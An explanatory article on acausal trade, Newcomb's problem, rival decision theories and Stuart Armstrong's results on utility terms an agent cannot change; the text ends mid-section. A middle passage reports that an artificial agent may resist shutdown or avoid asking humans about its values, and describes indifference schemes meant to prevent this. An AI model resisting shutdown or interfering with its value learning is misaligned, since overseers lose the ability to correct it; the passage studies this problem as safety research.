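# Acausal trade and the parts of a utility function that an agent cannot change

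## Utility functions, expected utility and rival decision theories

A person can care about a place they can never affect. Someone might hope that life is going well on a planet so far away that no signal from Earth will ever reach it. Should that hope make any difference to what they do here?

The answer seems to be no. If the distant planet will be the same whichever option the person takes, it makes no difference to any comparison between options, so they may as well ignore it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong stated a version of this answer mathematically in a short post, *An extended class of utility functions*, with the caveat "neglecting acausal trade". Acausal trade is a supposed kind of exchange between parties who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Whether it can happen, and whether it would give the person a reason to consider the distant planet, depends on questions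 in decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices) should choose given what it wants and believes.

### Utility and expectation

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents rarely know what will follow from an act, so they also need probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

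The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, which has the higher expected utility of 5.

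The sizes of these numbers matter, not just their order. Suppose the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10. The walker still likes being dry and unencumbered best and being wet least. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it behind.

Some changes to the numbers don't affect the decision, though. A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Doubling the original utilities and adding 3 gives 13, 3 and 23. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 13, and leaving it has 11. Taking it is still the better choice, and would be under any positive affine transformation, because each act's expected utility changes in the same way as the utilities of the individual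 outcomes. Utility functions that lead a given agent to the same decisions are *equivalent* for that agent.

Adding a constant to a utility function adds the same amount whatever the agent does. The distant planet's contribution seems similar, except that nobody knows how large it is. We can write the agent's total utility as u + v, where u is the part the agent can affect and v is the *unchangeable term*, the part whose value none of the agent's actions can cause to change. In the opening example, v measures how well life is going on the planet.

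Whether v then behaves like a constant depends on what one means by the expected value of v "if" the agent does something. Suppose a man has lost all contact with his sister but still cares whether she stays dry. His v is 10 if she carries an umbrella today and 0 if she doesn't, and he thinks the two are equally likely, so the expected value of v is 5. He also knows that they think alike, so he estimates an 80% chance that she takes her umbrella on days when he takes his, and a 20% chance on days when he leaves his.

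The *conditional expectation*, E(v|a), is the expected value of v given the information that the agent chooses act a. For the brother it is 8 if he takes his umbrella and 2 if he leaves it. The *causal expectation* is the expected value of v if the agent brings the act about, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. His choice has no effect on hers, so the causal expectation is 5 either way. Including v therefore adds six units in favour of taking the umbrella if the agent uses conditional expectations, but makes no more difference than a constant would if he uses causal ones.

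### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about which reading should guide choice since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she guessed that the agent would take that box alone. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already left and the contents of the opaque box are fixed.

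Count each dollar as one unit of utility. With conditional expectations the sums are:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box has a much higher expected payoff than taking both boxes if the predictor is 99% accurate, and it still has a higher one at any accuracy above 50.05%.

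Now suppose the contents of the opaque box are fixed, and let x be the probability that it already holds the million. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × x. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 × x + $1,000 × (1 − x), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × x + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever x is.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that an agent should use conditional expectations. Its followers choose the act they would be gladdest to learn they had chosen, so they take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Causal decision theory* is the view that only the effects of an act should count, so its followers take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy (producing a good result) and auspiciousness (producing a sign of one). In ordinary life the two usually go together. When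 the act and the state of the world together determine the outcome, the theories can disagree only if the act is evidence about a state it does not cause, such as the predictor's guess or the sister's umbrella.

People who take one box point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that anyone who finds a million in the opaque box could have had another thousand by taking both boxes. Some grant that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the prediction, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational after it.

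The smoking lesion problem is an awkward case for evidential decision theory. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and escaping cancer at 1,000,000. Because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, a straightforward evidential decision theorist abstains, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. An agent who follows some refined versions of the theory smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

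### Choosing an output and choosing a policy

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is meant to recommend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that gives the best results across all the places where that function is computed. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent runs the agent's own calculation, so the prediction depends on the result of that calculation. A lesion contains no model of the agent, so its presence does not depend on the decision. The difficulty is that the agent must imagine its function giving an output that it does not in fact give, which is a bit like imagining that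 6288 + 1048 equals some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

*Updateless evaluation* means choosing the policy, a complete plan for what to do on each observation, that is best by the agent's prior beliefs, without discarding possibilities that its observations have ruled out. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential decision theorists alike take both boxes once they see the million, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But by the agent's prior beliefs, with a predictor who is 99% accurate, the plan of leaving the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes is worth about $990,000 and the plan of taking both is worth $11,000. An updateless agent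 therefore leaves the $1,000 even after seeing that both boxes are full. The approach goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), whose first example was counterfactual mugging, in which an agent is asked to pay after losing a coin toss.

Functional decision theorists also leave the $1,000, but in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) attribute this to their refusal to update rather than to any special view of what depends on what. A causal decision theorist who evaluated policies without updating would do the same. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the whole line of argument is mistaken. He argues that with both boxes in view, taking both guarantees an extra $1,000, and that this isn't the wrong choice just because people disposed to make it usually find less money.

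### Acausal influence and acausal trade

The prediction in Newcomb's problem and the sister's umbrella are both examples of *acausal influence*, in which something depends on an agent's choice without being caused by it. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) described an extreme case. He imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double in the other half who is bound to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He stressed that it is not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done. A causal decision theorist can accept every fact in the story and still deny that the double's stone gives anyone a reason to throw.

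*Acausal trade* is an exchange in which agents who cannot interact each serve the other's utility because each expects the other's choice to depend on its own. Influence requires only that the choices depend on each other in some way, but trade also requires each side to give something up because the other does. Leslie and his double are not trading, because neither does anything for the other's sake or throws in return for the other's throw. Newcomb's predictor isn't trading either, since nothing in the puzzle requires her to want anything from the agent.

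An article on acausal trade on the forum LessWrong gives a toy example in which one agent mostly needs time and another mostly needs space. Suppose that each is in surroundings that suit the other, and can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants (the numbers are made up). Each gets 1 if both work for themselves and 10 if both work for each other. But an agent that works for itself while the other also works for it gets 11. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

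In ordinary trade, contracts, reputation and the threat of retaliation keep people from cheating to get the 11. Agents who never meet have none of these, so their bargain is supposed to rest on prediction. If each agent can predict the other well enough, it will foresee any plan to cheat at the last moment and withhold its help.

How separate the agents must be is partly a matter of terminology. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, counts a deal with one's own copy as acausal trade even if the copy is in the next room. He calls the trade "fully" acausal only when the copy is in another universe, where the two will not interact even after choosing.

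### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of an argument about cooperation. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprinted his June 1983 magazine column about a prisoner's dilemma that he had invited twenty friends by letter to play. Each friend telephoned in a single choice, which was played against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19, but a defector would always do better than a cooperator in the same game. Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners with the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Each should therefore choose the answer that would be best if everyone gave it, which is to cooperate. He called reasoners who understand this about one another "superrational", and insisted that this involved no magic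 or telepathy. Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Hofstadter never turned superrationality into a full theory. Gary Drescher developed the idea in his book *Good and Real*, which came out in May 2006 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Drescher held that an agent's own cooperation gives it grounds to expect cooperation from others who reason similarly, and he made this a basis for ethics. From 2009 much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, where Dai posted his theory that August. LessWrong's account of acausal trade drops the requirement that the parties be alike. They can have quite different goals, and an agent may have to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists.

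## When adding a term to a utility function changes no decision

Armstrong posted his result on LessWrong on 17 June 2014 so that readers could check it before he wrote something longer about how an artificial agent could learn its values. A positive affine transformation of a utility function changes no decision. Armstrong pointed out that, for a particular agent, many more functions lead to the same decisions.

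### The conditions and the proof

The affine rule holds because, for any positive number D, any number C and every act a,

E(Du + C | a) = D × E(u | a) + C.

The same act therefore comes out best, for every agent that maximises expected utility and in every situation.

Instead of a constant C, the added term can be a term v that varies from one possible world to another. The sum u + v may rank whole worlds quite differently from u. But Armstrong's result is that if none of the agent's available actions would change v, the agent can follow u + v instead of u and still make the same decisions. Whether this condition holds depends on the agent. An inhabitant of the distant planet can do a lot about how life goes there, and so can't drop the planet's term.

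Armstrong's example is a v that has the same value in every universe containing humans but can vary without limit among the others. It might add a million points for a universe that contains only happy octopuses and subtract a million for one that contains only miserable ones. A human who follows u would make the same choices by following u + v, because any universe in which a human makes a choice contains a human. Armstrong qualified this example with the words "neglecting acausal trade", since such trade might give a human's choice some bearing on universes without humans. For an alien deciding whether to create the first humans, v could matter a great deal even without acausal trade.

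Armstrong's most general condition lets the agent change v, as long as it can't change the expected value of v. Suppose the agent has to toss one of two fair coins, and v is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Tossing the left coin instead of the right one may well turn a 0 into a 10. But the expected value of v is 5 for both coins, so v gives no reason to prefer either.

In symbols, the condition is that E(v|a) = E(v|b) for any two acts a and b that are open to the agent at that point. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

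E(u + v | a) = E(u|a) + E(v|a)

E(u + v | b) = E(u|b) + E(v|b).

If the condition holds, the v terms are equal, so subtracting one line from the other cancels them and leaves E(u|a) − E(u|b). Therefore a is better than b according to u + v exactly when it is better according to u. The proof doesn't require v to be small, or even to be a utility function in the ordinary sense. For instance, v could depend on what the agent has learned as well as on how the world turns out.

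The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If v favours one act by 1 unit and u favours the other by 10, adding v does not change the choice. But any v that favours one act over another, however slightly, will change the decision of an agent whose u is close enough to a tie.

Armstrong's condition compares only the acts available at a single decision, so one has to check it separately for each decision. Suppose a woman cares whether a tree grows in the garden of a house that she is leaving for good. On her last morning there, she can plant one, so she has to take the tree into account. A year later, on the other side of an ocean, she can ignore it because she can no longer affect whether it grows. The expected value of v can still change between decisions. A letter from the new owner might raise or lower it, but would do so equally for all her options.

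Armstrong used the notation of conditional expectations but didn't emphasize the choice. When a commenter objected that he should condition on the counterfactual in which the agent takes an act, not on the act itself, Armstrong replied that he wasn't looking at subtleties like that. Any v that no act can change satisfies the general condition if the expectations are causal, but it may not if they are conditional, as in the case of the brother and sister with umbrellas.

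### A correction for luck

The example that motivated the general condition is a term that cancels out good and bad luck. Let e be what the agent knows, including which act it has chosen, and let f be a new piece of evidence from the outside world. The correction term is

T(e,f) = E(u|e) − E(u|e,f),

which is the agent's expected utility before the news minus its expected utility after it. Bad news makes T positive, which makes up for the loss. Good news makes T negative, which takes away the gain. An agent with the utility function u + T therefore has the same expected utility after the news as before it, whatever the news is.

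Armstrong applied this to an agent that values each dollar at one unit. It can have $49 for certain, or it can bet on a fair coin that pays nothing on heads and $100 on tails. A reader worked out the values in a comment, and Armstrong confirmed them:

| Event | u | T | u + T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Bet, before the toss | 50 (expected) | 0 | 50 |
| Bet, coin lands heads | 0 | 50 | 50 |
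| Bet, coin lands tails | 100 | −50 | 50 |

The bet is better than the sure $49 by one unit, with or without T. The agent's choice does affect T, which stays at 0 if the agent declines the bet and ends up at either 50 or −50 if it accepts, but the agent cannot change T's average, which is 0 either way.

That average is zero for any evidence, not just a coin toss. Before f arrives, the expected value of T is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by the probability of the news that would produce it:

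Σ p(f|e) × T(e,f) = E(u|e) − Σ p(f|e) × E(u|e,f) = E(u|e) − E(u|e) = 0.

The second step relies on what Armstrong calls conservation of expected evidence. What an agent expects now must equal the average of what it would expect after each possible piece of news. Otherwise it could predict which way the news would shift its expectations, and it should have shifted them already. The agent collects more corrections as evidence comes in, but at each decision the expected value of future corrections is zero for every option.

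For this to work, the designer has to calculate T from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the designer thinks tails has a 60% chance, while the agent thinks the coin is fair. The designer puts the expected value of the bet at $60, so T is 60 on heads and −40 on tails. The agent now expects to gain 10 units from T by betting. It will turn down a sure $55 in order to bet, even though it thinks the bet is worth only $50.

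### Agents whose values change

Armstrong wanted corrections of this kind for agents that change their values. A designer may want an artificial agent to learn its values from people while it works. But the values it already has can give it a reason to interfere with the learning.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether it should produce cakes or deaths, and thinks the two answers equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a human for the right answer first. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose it can already tell that the human would answer "cake". If it asks, it will come to value only cake and bake one, which is worth 1, so it doesn't ask.

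One remedy has the same form as the condition on v. In *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, Armstrong considered an agent whose expected credence in each candidate utility function is the same whichever action it takes. If such an agent knows that the human would answer "cake", it must already value cake, whether or not it asks.

This condition turned out to be too weak. Suppose the agent has one chance to produce either a cake or a death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds 10% of the time. The agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks a task at random, it succeeds 55% of the time, and because it gives each value a weight of one half, its expected utility is 0.275. Then it overhears someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. The agent learns nothing about whether cake or death is right, so its degrees of belief stay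 at 50% and the condition holds. But its expected utility can now be no higher than 0.1, so it would have preferred to silence the speaker. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong strengthened the condition so that it holds given any fact, such as the fact that cake is the hard task. He added that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies it.

Armstrong's alternative was to compensate the agent for changing. His *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) introduces the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor can switch to Oxfam and lose nothing.

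A designer can compensate an artificial agent directly in utility. Suppose the agent is to change from u to a new utility function w. At the moment of the change, its overall utility becomes

w − E(w | change) + E(u | no change),

plus any constants from earlier changes. The agent can make sense of "no change" because a random process has a minute chance of blocking the signal that tells it to change.

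Suppose the agent expects 20 units of u if it keeps its old values, and 3 units of w if it changes. The added constants come to 20 − 3 = 17, so after the change it expects 3 + 17 = 20, the same as without it. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing the change, speeding it up, or preparing for its new values. If an action today raised the expected w from 3 to 8, the constants would fall to 12 and the total would still be 20. The agent therefore acts only on u before the change and only on w after it.

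Armstrong's first formula subtracted the expected value of u, where the final version subtracts the expected value of w. The case w = u − 10 shows the mistake. By the ordinary affine rule, u and w are equivalent, so the agent should be indifferent to changing from u to w. But under the first formula, the change would have left the agent 10 units worse off, so it would have resisted.

The idea grew out of an earlier proposal for an off switch. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Convincing it that nobody will ever press the switch would give it a false belief, with unpredictable results. Armstrong instead proposed sending the shutdown signal through a random process that nearly always lets it pass, and giving each world in which the signal passes the same utility as the matching world in which it doesn't. The agent then has no reason to guard against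 the signal, even though all its beliefs are true.

Indifference has drawbacks. Suppose an indifferent agent can gain 5 units of u now or 8 units later, but not both, and knows its values will change before then. It will wait, because an agent that kept u would do better by waiting. But by then it no longer cares about u, so it collects neither. It is also willing to sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. And it doesn't care whether it learns about its values, as *Learning values versus indifference* observes.

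### Rewards already received

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, has a simpler case of a term that cancels out. A reward function gives the agent a reward at each step, based on what it has done and observed so far. A utility function assigns a number to a whole world without giving the agent anything. In *Utility versus Reward function* (2018), Armstrong proved that either kind of function can be converted into the other without changing the agent's decisions, when the agent knows how many steps it will take.

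We can turn rewards into a utility function by defining the utility of a world as the total reward the agent gets in it. Suppose an agent has collected 7 units of reward and has one step left, at which it can get either 2 more or 5 more. The options are worth 2 and 5 in future reward, and 9 and 12 in utility. The difference is 3 in both cases, because the agent can't change the 7 units it already has, and they add equally to both options. If it had collected only 4 units earlier, those would also have added equally to both.

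The opposite conversion uses some plan as a baseline. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in its expected utility, assuming it follows the baseline from then on. Future rewards add up to the final utility minus the current expected utility of following the baseline. The agent can't change the amount subtracted, so maximising future reward also maximises expected utility.

Going from utility to rewards can fail if the agent acts forever. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent always chooses A and 0 if it ever chooses B, and the baseline is to choose B every time. After any finite number of steps, following the baseline from then on leads to a utility of 0, so the reward is always 0 whatever the agent does. The agent then has no reason to choose A forever, even though doing so would give a utility of 1. Going from rewards to utility still works in the endless case if the rewards are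 bounded and the agent discounts later ones. All of Armstrong's proofs assume that the agent can calculate its expectations exactly, which no real agent can.

### What the other players do

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A player's payoff often includes a part that the player can't affect because it depends only on what the other players do. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows how to split any finite game into three components, and this part of each player's payoff is the *nonstrategic component*. The potential component captures the extent to which the players might as well share a single goal, and the harmonic component captures conflict like that in rock-paper-scissors.

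When the other players' actions are held fixed, the nonstrategic component adds the same amount to a player's payoff from every option. Two games that differ only in this component therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

Take the toy example of acausal trade, in which two agents can each produce 1 unit for themselves or 10 units for the other. To find the nonstrategic component, take each choice that the other agent might make and average the player's payoffs over the player's own options:

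| Player | Other agent | Payoff | Nonstrategic component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for itself | Helps | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps | Helps | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Works for itself | Works for itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps | Works for itself | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each agent gets 1 unit more by working for itself, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to work for themselves. If we delete the nonstrategic component, this remains the only equilibrium, but it is now also the best outcome for both agents. In the full game, each agent gets 1 at the equilibrium, though both could have had 10.

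The nonstrategic component can determine how good or bad an equilibrium is without affecting which outcomes are equilibria. Candogan and colleagues showed that changing this component alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the toy example, everything that an agent stands to gain from trade is in the nonstrategic component. Deleting it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged because the definition of Nash equilibrium holds the other agent's choice fixed while a player considers changing its own. Causal expectations also hold the other agent's choice fixed.

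How much of a payoff counts as nonstrategic depends partly on how one describes the game. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposition of Games*, give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The nonstrategic component of this game is zero. If we list the first player's tails as two separate options, that player's average payoff becomes (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 against heads and 1/3 against tails. The game now has a nonstrategic component, though the players' situation hasn't changed.

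### Where the result fails

Armstrong's proof requires the utility function to be a sum of its parts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes somebody who cares about their own pleasure and that of three friends, and prefers all four to have the same amount. This person would rather have everyone at level 2 than three people at 2 and one at 8, and would rather have everyone at 8 than three at 8 and one at 2.

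Suppose the three friends have moved far away, and the person can now choose only their own level of pleasure, 2 or 8. The person should choose 2 if the friends are all at 2, and 8 if the friends are all at 8. The person can't control the friends' pleasure any more than life on the distant planet, and nobody is predicting or copying anyone. But the person still has to consider the friends' pleasure to choose correctly.

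Preferences like these are not strongly separable, which means that how an agent ranks two options sometimes depends on what the options have in common. In 1960 Gérard Debreu proved that when at least three things matter to an agent, a sum with one term for each thing can represent its preferences among outcomes without uncertainty if and only if those preferences are strongly separable. The theorem assumes that the preferences are complete and consistent, and it requires a technical condition in some infinite cases.

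The part an agent can't change can still affect its decisions when chance is involved. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her total wealth in thousands of pounds. She can have £4,000 for certain, or an even chance of £9,000 or nothing. If she has no other money, the sure £4,000 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so she should take the sure money. Now suppose she also has £16,000 in a trust that she can't touch. The sure £4,000 then gives her a utility of √20, or about 4.47, and the gamble gives her an expected utility of (√16 + √25)/2 = 4.5, so she should gamble. Her choice changes because the amount the trust adds to her utility depends on how much other money she has.

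An agent can ignore the fixed part of some utility functions that aren't sums. The textbook also has an exercise about someone whose utility is their wealth multiplied by their height. If the person's height is fixed, it multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, like the D in Du + C, so the person can ignore it.

The agent must also maximise expected utility. A very cautious agent that always picks the option with the best worst case declines Armstrong's coin bet, because it compares a sure $49 with the possibility of getting nothing. Adding T to its utility function makes the worst result of the bet worth 50, so it accepts. The expected value of T is still zero, but this agent doesn't decide by expected values.

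## How a term outside causal control can still affect a choice

Whether an agent whose utility is simply u + v can ignore v depends on which kind of expectation it uses.

### The two parts of a comparison

Suppose the agent is choosing between acts a and b. The advantage of a over b is

E(u + v | a) − E(u + v | b) = [E(u|a) − E(u|b)] + [E(v|a) − E(v|b)].

The first bracket is the difference in the part of utility that the agent can affect, and the second is the difference in the unchangeable term. Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers u by 4 units for the man who has lost contact with his sister. With conditional expectations, the second bracket is 8 − 2 = 6, so taking the umbrella is better by −4 + 6 = 2 units. With causal expectations, the second bracket is 5 − 5 = 0, so leaving the umbrella at home is better by 4 units.

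The second bracket is always zero for causal expectations. Let K be a full description of everything that the agent's act does not cause. Since v depends only on K, its expected value if the agent chooses a is one of these:

- Conditional: the sum, over every possible K, of p(K|a) × v(K).
- Causal: the sum, over every possible K, of p(K) × v(K).

The act a does not appear in the causal sum, so the sum is the same for every act. The conditional sum can vary, because learning that the agent chose a may make some descriptions K more likely than others. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, derives causal decision theory from evidential decision theory with a single change, replacing p(K|a) with p(K).

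Functional decision theorists keep the causal formula but disagree with causal decision theorists about what belongs in K. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that functional decision theorists exclude from K anything that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, even if the agent's physical act has no effect on it. If a copy's choice determines v, then v no longer depends on K alone, and the second bracket can be nonzero.

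### Paperclips and staples

Armstrong admitted that acausal trade still confused him, so in *Acausal trade barriers* he worked with a simpler problem. Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. They have no causal contact. As in the toy example of acausal trade, each can make either 1 of the item it values (defect) or 10 of the item the other values (cooperate). They reason identically and know it, and differ only in where they are and what they want.

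For Clippy, u is the number of paperclips it makes itself, and v is the number Stapley makes. Clippy makes 1 fewer paperclip if it cooperates. It can't change v, which is 10 if Stapley cooperates and 0 if not. But the two reason identically, so either both cooperate or both defect. If Clippy conditions its expected utility on its own choice, cooperating is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and defecting is worth 1 + 0 = 1. Stapley's position is the same, so both cooperate.

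If Clippy dropped v, it would compare 0 with 1 and defect. So u and u + v are not equivalent for Clippy, even though v is outside its causal control. They would be equivalent if Clippy used causal expectations, because it would then defect with or without v.

One reader objected that paperclips and staples take different materials, so no real pair of agents would be in perfectly symmetrical positions. Armstrong replied that he had assumed symmetry to get a case of acausal trade that he could model. He wanted to stop the cooperation, and did so by modifying the two utility functions. Cooperation can still be the better choice without perfect symmetry. Suppose Clippy thinks Stapley will cooperate with probability p if Clippy cooperates, and with probability q if Clippy defects. The *link strength*, k, is p − q. The expected value of v is 10p if Clippy cooperates and 10q if it defects, so the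 second bracket is 10p − 10q = 10k. The first bracket is −1, so cooperating is better if 10k > 1, or k > 0.1.

In general, if cooperating costs an agent c and the other's cooperation is worth B to it, cooperation pays when

k × B > c.

The link strength is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for agents whose choices are independent. It is negative if they tend to make opposite choices, in which case cooperating is never worthwhile.

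A high chance of receiving help is not enough to justify cooperating. Suppose Stapley cooperates 95% of the time when Clippy does and 90% of the time when Clippy doesn't. Then k is only 0.05, and Clippy should defect, because it will very probably get its 10 paperclips anyway. If the two figures are 30% and 15%, Stapley is much less likely to help, but k is 0.15. Clippy gains 1.5 units of v on average by cooperating and loses 1 unit of u, so it should cooperate.

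Whether Clippy should use conditional expectations at all is a separate question. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when two players run the same source code, "changing one player's policy" can mean either altering that player's compiled program alone or changing how the code compiles wherever it is run, which changes both players. Causal decision theorists use the first meaning and defect, while functional decision theorists use the second and cooperate. Evidential decision theorists also cooperate.

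### A prisoner's dilemma with one component removed

Cooperating lowers Clippy's utility by 1 whatever Stapley does. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the loss from cooperating depends on what the other player does. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

The nonstrategic component, averaged over the player's own options, is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 if the other player cooperates and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 if the other player defects. Subtracting it leaves a second game:

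| Player | Other player | Payoff | Nonstrategic component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Candogan and colleagues call two games "strategically equivalent" if they differ only in this component. They are equivalent for a causal reasoner. In both games, defecting gains 2 units if the other player cooperates and 1 unit if the other player defects, so the causal reasoner always defects.

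An agent who plays against a perfect copy and uses conditional expectations cooperates in the original game, because mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1. With the nonstrategic component removed, these outcomes yield −1 and 0.5, so the agent defects.

Now suppose the other player is an imperfect copy that makes the same choice as the agent with probability r. In the original game,

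- cooperating is worth 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r
- defecting is worth 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better if 7r > 5, that is, if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. In the second game, cooperating is worth −0.5 − 0.5r and defecting is worth 1 − 0.5r. Defecting is better by 1.5 units whatever r is, so no degree of similarity makes cooperating better.

In the original game, the advantage of cooperating is 7r − 5, of which −1.5 comes from the remainder and 7r − 3.5 from the nonstrategic component. If the other player's choice is as likely to match as not, r is 0.5 and the nonstrategic component adds nothing. For a perfect copy, r is 1 and the nonstrategic component adds 3.5 units in favour of cooperating, while nothing else in the game favours it.

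A matching probability of 5/7 corresponds to a link strength of k = 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7. But k alone doesn't always determine whether the agent should cooperate, because what the agent gives up by cooperating varies in this game. If the other player never cooperates with a defector, k only has to exceed 1/3. If the other player always cooperates with a cooperator, k has to exceed 1/2, because the agent then has more chances to get the 5 by defecting.

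### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that anyone who has settled what to do in the prisoners' dilemma has settled what to do in Newcomb's problem, and vice versa. He imagined two prisoners who can each cooperate by leaving $1,000 or defect by taking it. Each gets a million dollars if and only if the other cooperates.

Each prisoner can get an extra thousand by taking it, and can do nothing to affect whether the million arrives. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. The only apparent difference is that the million there depends on a prediction, while here it depends on the other prisoner's choice. But it doesn't matter when the prediction is made, or whether anybody thinks of it as a prediction, as long as the agent's choice has no effect on it. One excellent way to predict a choice is to put a replica of the agent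 in the same situation and see what it does. The other prisoner is already in the same situation, and is a replica of sorts, though perhaps a poor one.

Even a poor replica may predict an agent's choice well enough for evidential and causal decision theorists to disagree about what to do. Lewis calculated that they disagree when the prediction's average reliability, taken over the cases where the agent takes the thousand and where the agent leaves it, exceeds (1 + c/B)/2. In Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, that threshold is 50.05%. Average reliability equals (1 + k)/2, so Lewis's condition is equivalent to k > c/B. Clippy and Stapley would need an average reliability above 55%.

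Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the prisoners are and however sure they are of choosing alike, because each would get a thousand dollars less by leaving it. His argument therefore doesn't show that cooperation is rational, but it does make it hard to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem while defecting against a close enough copy. It also makes Newcomb's problem hard to dismiss as too outlandish to matter, since Lewis considered prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". Leslie, whose story of a double in the other half of the universe built on this paper, thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points.

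### Managing the news

Clippy's cooperation is evidence that v is large, but it doesn't make v any larger. In 1981 Lewis charged evidential decision theorists with an irrational policy of "managing the news", meaning that they act to get good news about things they can't control, as an ostrich might try to avoid danger by not looking at it.

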